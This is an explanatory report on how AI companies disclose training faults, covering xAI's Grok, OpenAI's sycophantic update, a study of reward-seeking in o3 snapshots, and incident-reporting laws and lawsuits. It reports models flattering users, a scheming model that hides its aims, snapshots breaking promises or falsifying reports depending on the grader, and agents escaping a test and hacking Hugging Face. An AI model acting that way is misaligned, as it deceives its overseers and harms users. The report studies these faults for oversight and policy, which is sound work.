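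xAI's account in May shows what is lost when a company looks for a culprit instead. It was the second time that year that xAI had blamed an employee. In February, after someone had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, the co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to a person who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The more useful question was why one person could alter what Grok told the public at 3:15 in the morning. xAI promised better checks in May, and in July unwanted instructions reached Grok again, this time through old code.

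### Why they are not enough

The main weakness of learning about training only from public incidents is that they overrepresent the faults that are easiest to see. People complain about what they can recognise in a single conversation, such as a mention of goblins or praise for a stupid business plan. A reward signal that made a model slightly too confident about medicine, or slightly more favourable to its owner's political views, might affect far more answers without producing a memorable screenshot.

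The company also decides where its explanation stops. xAI had an interest in locating the fault in old instructions rather than in Grok itself, and OpenAI had an interest in telling a funny story about goblins without addressing the complaint about overfamiliarity. This doesn't make either account false, but readers can't assume that a missing detail is unimportant. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's post found it reasonable if one trusted the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure people.

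Explaining a fault voluntarily also did not oblige any of these companies to complete the explanation, whatever the law may separately require. OpenAI called its sycophancy diagnosis an early assessment and never published a later one. It answered questions it had invited from Redwood about scored reasoning, but by the end of July 2025 it had given no similar reply to Georgetown Law's uninvited open questions about the April update.

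### Scheming, the fault nobody would report

All these difficulties are worse for a model that schemes, meaning one that hides its aims from the people who train it. The April model flattered nearly everyone, so people noticed the fault within a day or two. A scheming model would have good reason to be pleasant, accurate and unremarkable while it expected people to be checking. It would draw no complaints, and it might well win an A/B test. If companies explained training only after a public fault, the public could learn a lot about visible faults like the goblins without learning anything about scheming.

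That is a valid objection to relying on complaints, and no description of a reward signal would reveal a hidden aim by itself. But a model's aims depend partly on what its training rewarded, so researchers who know the reward can study whether it tends to produce a model that does what its developers want or one that does whatever it predicts will score well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and uses "grader" for whatever scores the model's output. A reward-seeking model may pursue a good score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The second case would be scheming, but the paper's test does not distinguish it from the first.

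A sincere model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They could not simply describe the grader in the prompt, because capable models often suspect a test. One model that read about a grader's preference treated this as a trap and did the opposite.

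Instead they had a language model write thousands of fake news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained the model on them. In one set, OpenAI's graders rewarded a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents had to set the grader against someone else, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The measure is a simple subtraction:

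grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share when the user prefers them

A model that ignored both would score zero, and one that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training. That is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how well the method works outside simple tasks.

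*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for four snapshots of o3, taken at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the others. When the documents set users against leadership, or either against a fictional European law, preferences changed much less from snapshot to snapshot.

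The most striking result concerns honesty, in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
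|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot could appear very honest or very dishonest depending on which behavior it predicted would score well. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator, showed a similar pattern. Models that had learned to cheat for reward were also more responsive to the grader. The average gap rose from 33 points to 86 in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 in a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

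These snapshots differ from the o3 that people used, and the tasks involved code rather than conversation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they didn't measure flattery. Still, their result gives some support to Adler's warning that a model told not to flatter might learn to hold back only where it would be caught. Nothing published suggests that GPT-5 behaves this way, but its good sycophancy score could not rule it out.

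Outsiders can test the reward designs that companies disclose. To study OpenAI's click signal, researchers could take an open model and teach one copy that graders reward a thumbs-up while developers want candour, and another copy the reverse. They could then compare how often each copy praises a hopeless plan. They could also reproduce the goblin fault on a small scale by rewarding a harmless habit under one prompt and looking for it under others, then repeat this with a habit that matters more. The more a company discloses about its signals and their weights, the more closely such experiments can match its real training.

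Disclosure may carry a risk, since future models will read it. Højmark and colleagues showed that documents about what a grader rewards can change a model's behaviour. The effect of a few blog posts would be far weaker, because they trained each copy of the model on about 9,000 documents with no ordinary text mixed in. The risk justifies care with details that would help a model recognise a particular test, but it is a poor reason to hide the general purpose of a reward signal.

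But experiments on open models can't show what a company's own model has learned. Højmark and colleagues want developers to look for reward-seeking during training, not only after release, which requires access to the unfinished model. Most of these researchers work at Apollo Research, outside OpenAI, and could study the o3 snapshots only because OpenAI chose to collaborate. ChatGPT's users never talked to those versions of the model, so no public complaint could have led the researchers to them.

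## What laws, regulators and courts can require after an incident

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, no law in the United States or the European Union specifically required an AI company to report that kind of fault or explain which reward signal had caused it. California, New York and the EU have since adopted rules on reporting AI incidents. These rules mainly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so flattery counts only if someone can link it to serious harm. Regulators and plaintiffs can demand much more, including training records, but most of what they obtain is not made public. At the end of November 2026, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after a model breaks out of its limits.

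### State laws written for catastrophes

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4o, so the law might not have covered it at all. For models that it does cover, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

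- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

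A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The April update fits none of these definitions well. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model flattered its users rather than deceiving OpenAI. The mental health crises and deaths that The New York Times found among ChatGPT users did not arise from a single incident. Loss of control is the closest fit, because SB 53 does not define the phrase and OpenAI had not intended the flattery. But OpenAI could withdraw the model at any time, and a lawyer would still have to show that the loss of control had injured someone.

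Even if an incident had to be reported, the report would reveal little about training. A developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could have met those requirements without mentioning clicks. California exempts the reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains.

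SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report whenever it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report must cover topics such as languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks, but it does not have to cover reward signals. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but that protection would not have covered a tester's concern that HH praised people too much.

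A far more dangerous incident has since fallen outside California's AI law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI has asked California to widen the law, but its proposed definition would still not cover a flattering chatbot. The definition, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, concerns models that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

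New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's. If the definition of a critical safety incident is one of them, the April 2025 update would not have triggered the New York law either. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also drops an earlier proposal for outside audits. An auditor with access to training records would have had a better chance of finding the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks than an official reading an incident report.

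| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services |
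| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The New York entries follow summaries by two law firms, Fisher Phillips for the deadline and Davis Polk for the recipient.

### The European Union's wider definition

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of several outcomes, including "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The Act requires reporting for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses one if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply. The code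 covers mental as well as physical harm.

If a European user had stopped taking medication because the April model encouraged it, and had ended up in hospital, that would plausibly be a serious incident, since the model need not be the only cause. The screenshot of ChatGPT congratulating someone for stopping their medication would not be enough, because it shows a bad answer but no known injury. OpenAI would also have had to learn about the hospital stay, and in April 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

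An incident report under the code should include a root cause analysis, as far as the company can provide one. The analysis could identify a reward signal as the cause, but a company might also say only that "the model was too agreeable".

Another duty in the AI Act relates much more directly to reward signals and applies even without an incident. Companies must keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the main design choices in training and "what the model is designed to optimise for". OpenAI probably could not document that properly without describing its primary reward signal. But the public would not see the description, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential information and trade secrets.

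None of these rules applied in April 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began that August, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market, including GPT-4o, into line. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. The European Commission could not inspect models, restrict their sale or fine companies until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August report on the new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that hacked other systems rather than over sycophancy.

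The Hugging Face hack shows how the European and Californian rules differ in practice. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the hack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU does not require an independent investigation or make companies routinely share what they learn with other developers. GovAI recommends an investigation after serious incidents and a duty to report near misses. A near-miss rule could cover the medication conversation if regulators applied it to dangerous advice as well as escaped agents.

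GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. In a case like the April update, this could mean keeping HH along with the rejected candidate versions and the training records. Investigators could then compare the versions months later, instead of relying on the tests the company chose to run in the first week.

### What regulators have demanded

State attorneys general have come closest to treating sycophancy itself as a legal problem. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They demanded that the companies "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*).

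The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises the letter's training-based definition of sycophancy as describing a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by tailoring its answers to exploit human evaluators. The April update fits this definition well because users who click a thumbs-up are human evaluators, although OpenAI had balanced their approval against other signals. The attorneys general argued that sycophantic outputs could be "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. They also pointed to existing state laws that require companies to warn of risks and avoid selling defective products.

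The attorneys general's demands included transparent third-party audits for signs of sycophancy and delusion, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys General Demand Urgent Fix*. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to respond, according to The Verge Today. An audit of the April model's answers could have detected its flattery without revealing the cause. A letter can't compel a company to act, but an attorney general who gets no satisfactory reply can investigate or sue.

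Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations.

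What OpenAI knew, and when, matters to claims about misleading statements. In the April case, the obvious records to request would be the testers' Slack messages and the A/B test results. Records of the reward signals would be relevant to the claim about engagement because they could show whether the model was rewarded for winning users' approval, for bringing them back, or both.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand documents without first showing that an incident met a legal threshold. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands more than 50 pages long for records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised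 to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

The incidents behind these subpoenas mostly involve models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC has not published the exact wording of its demands, so it is unclear whether they cover the reward signals of a retired chatbot, though the agency could certainly write one that did. Companies' responses normally stay confidential unless the agency uses them in a case, so the public might learn of a reward signal only through a complaint or settlement.

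The White House has been less consistent. On 9 October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies must immediately disclose and fix incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. The announcement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials were still designing the reporting process in November, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The mandate treats reporting as a national security matter, so applying it to the April 2025 update would be a stretch.

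### What the lawsuits allege

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. They allege that over several months ChatGPT helped him plan his death and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them. They blame GPT-4o's sycophancy and humanlike manner, which they attribute to "deliberate design choices", according to Fortune (2025). Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

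OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both sides could be right about the conversations, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. It is harder to determine whether those answers caused the death.

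Many more suits have followed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, had filed about a dozen with other lawyers before adding four in October 2026. California's courts have grouped many of the suits into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Some suits allege harm to someone other than the user. In one, a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)).

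The April update cannot have caused all of these harms. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before the update began rolling out. A mass shooting at Florida State University, over which another woman is suing OpenAI, also preceded the update, on 17 April. OpenAI argues in that case that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Alice Carrier, whose mother is also suing, died in early July, two months after the rollback. If sycophancy contributed to Raine's and Carrier's deaths by suicide, it came from versions that OpenAI had not withdrawn.

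The suits therefore challenge GPT-4o more broadly, often starting with its original launch in May 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed its safety testing into a single week. It quotes an employee who said that colleagues planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The Washington Post had already reported that remark in July 2024, so the suit did not uncover it. The remark also concerns the original launch, not the April 2025 update.

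The Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also includes former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's accusation that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever made the accusation in a memo to OpenAI's board, and it came out through a different case, Elon Musk's suit against the company, in which Sutskever answered questions about it under oath. Lawsuits can evidently bring internal documents to light, although this memo concerns how Altman ran the company and does not cover reward signals.

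Courts have so far addressed procedure more than training. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder and suicide to proceed alongside a related state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT had driven the man to kill his mother. No court is known to have found that GPT-4o's reward signals made the model defective.

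### How a suit could reach the reward signals

A claim of defective design gives plaintiffs a good reason to ask about training. Under one of California's tests for such claims, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The court can also consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. OpenAI might try to avoid that burden of proof by arguing that software like ChatGPT does not count as a product for such claims, or that its design caused no injury.

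For a chatbot, a safer alternative could be the same model trained with a lower weight on clicks or with a penalty for sycophancy. Plaintiffs would want to know whether OpenAI had built such a version and how it performed. Ablation results would be strong evidence for one side or the other. The rejected candidates the Times described could matter for the same reason.

The evidence may still never become public. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant material, but judges often let companies mark trade secrets as confidential. Many cases settle before trial, when lawyers would present the material in open court. The order that coordinated the California cases paused them and barred discovery motions until a court assigned a trial judge, which delayed any dispute over training records.

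A lawsuit can also only compel disclosure of training records relevant to the injury at issue. Adam Raine died before the April update, so OpenAI could object to handing over records about a click signal it added afterwards. His parents might answer that the records would help show what had made earlier versions sycophantic. A user harmed during the few days the update was live would have a much stronger claim to them.

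### Does liability make companies say less?

When a company publicly explains its mistakes, the explanation may be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. For example, a plaintiff could quote OpenAI's admission that launching the April update was "the wrong call." California bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that the risk of a lawsuit doesn't discourage companies from making them. But the rule doesn't necessarily cover a company's account of what went wrong, and the state's Supreme Court has held that it doesn't apply to strict product liability.

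What a company discloses about an incident can be used against it in court, as lawyers advising on future postmortems will know. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack itself, and within months the state attorneys general were citing its admissions in their suits. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

There have been signs of caution since then, though none proves that fear of liability caused it. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face hack, but only over an 18-day period. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A lawyer trying to prove negligence would ask about both. OpenAI did not respond to the site's request for comment, and the limits could have other reasons, such as security.

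OpenAI's two accounts of faulty rewards also fit the theory. In May 2025, before the Raines sued, it discussed a fault that might have harmed people. In April 2026, with many suits pending, it gave its most detailed account of a reward signal, but that fault only led to frequent references to goblins. The greater detail may also reflect the year the company had had to improve its methods.

Despite the lawsuits, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to disclose serious faults in 2026, including errors in training and unauthorised hacking by their models. Liability has therefore not stopped disclosure completely, but it may affect which details the companies include, which is much harder for outsiders to detect.

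In mid-November 2026 the White House task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials believed the old approach might have a "chilling effect" on sharing information, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company. The advice would not protect a company from private suits like the Raines', and it does not bind the state attorneys general.

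### How aviation and medicine protect candid reports

American aviation has long kept learning from mistakes separate from punishing them. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

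The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the Board's conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages, although they can use facts its investigators collected. The public therefore gets a detailed explanation, and injured people can still sue.

A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals a different protection. They can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain them. The law does not protect the original medical records. A similar law for AI might protect a company's postmortem but still let courts obtain its training logs, test scores and internal messages. Companies would then face less risk in explaining an incident honestly, and people who were harmed could still get the evidence.

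Admitting mistakes may also be less expensive than lawyers fear. The rate of new lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell by about two-thirds after they began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation where it was due, Kachalia and colleagues reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other trends may explain part of the fall. The comparison with OpenAI is also limited because the hospitals offered money and OpenAI's posts did not.

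Copying NASA's programme would be difficult because there are so few leading AI companies that a report about the April update would identify OpenAI even without its name. GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. For the April update, a useful condition would have been that OpenAI name the primary reward signal and publish the results of an ablation. Protecting a vague report would benefit the company but teach other developers very little.

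### The federal bills

Three proposals before Congress, none of which is law, would give the federal government more direct access to AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

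Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on a case like the April update would depend on what the regulator chose to evaluate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could have delayed the April update if it covered revisions of existing models and the evaluators tested for sycophancy.

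The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would come closest to overseeing reward signals, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could ask about a new click signal before anyone complained, provided the law let them see training decisions and not just finished models. The draft would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. This might help someone whose systems a model had hacked, but someone who stopped taking their medication because of ChatGPT's flattery would be a user, not a third party. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
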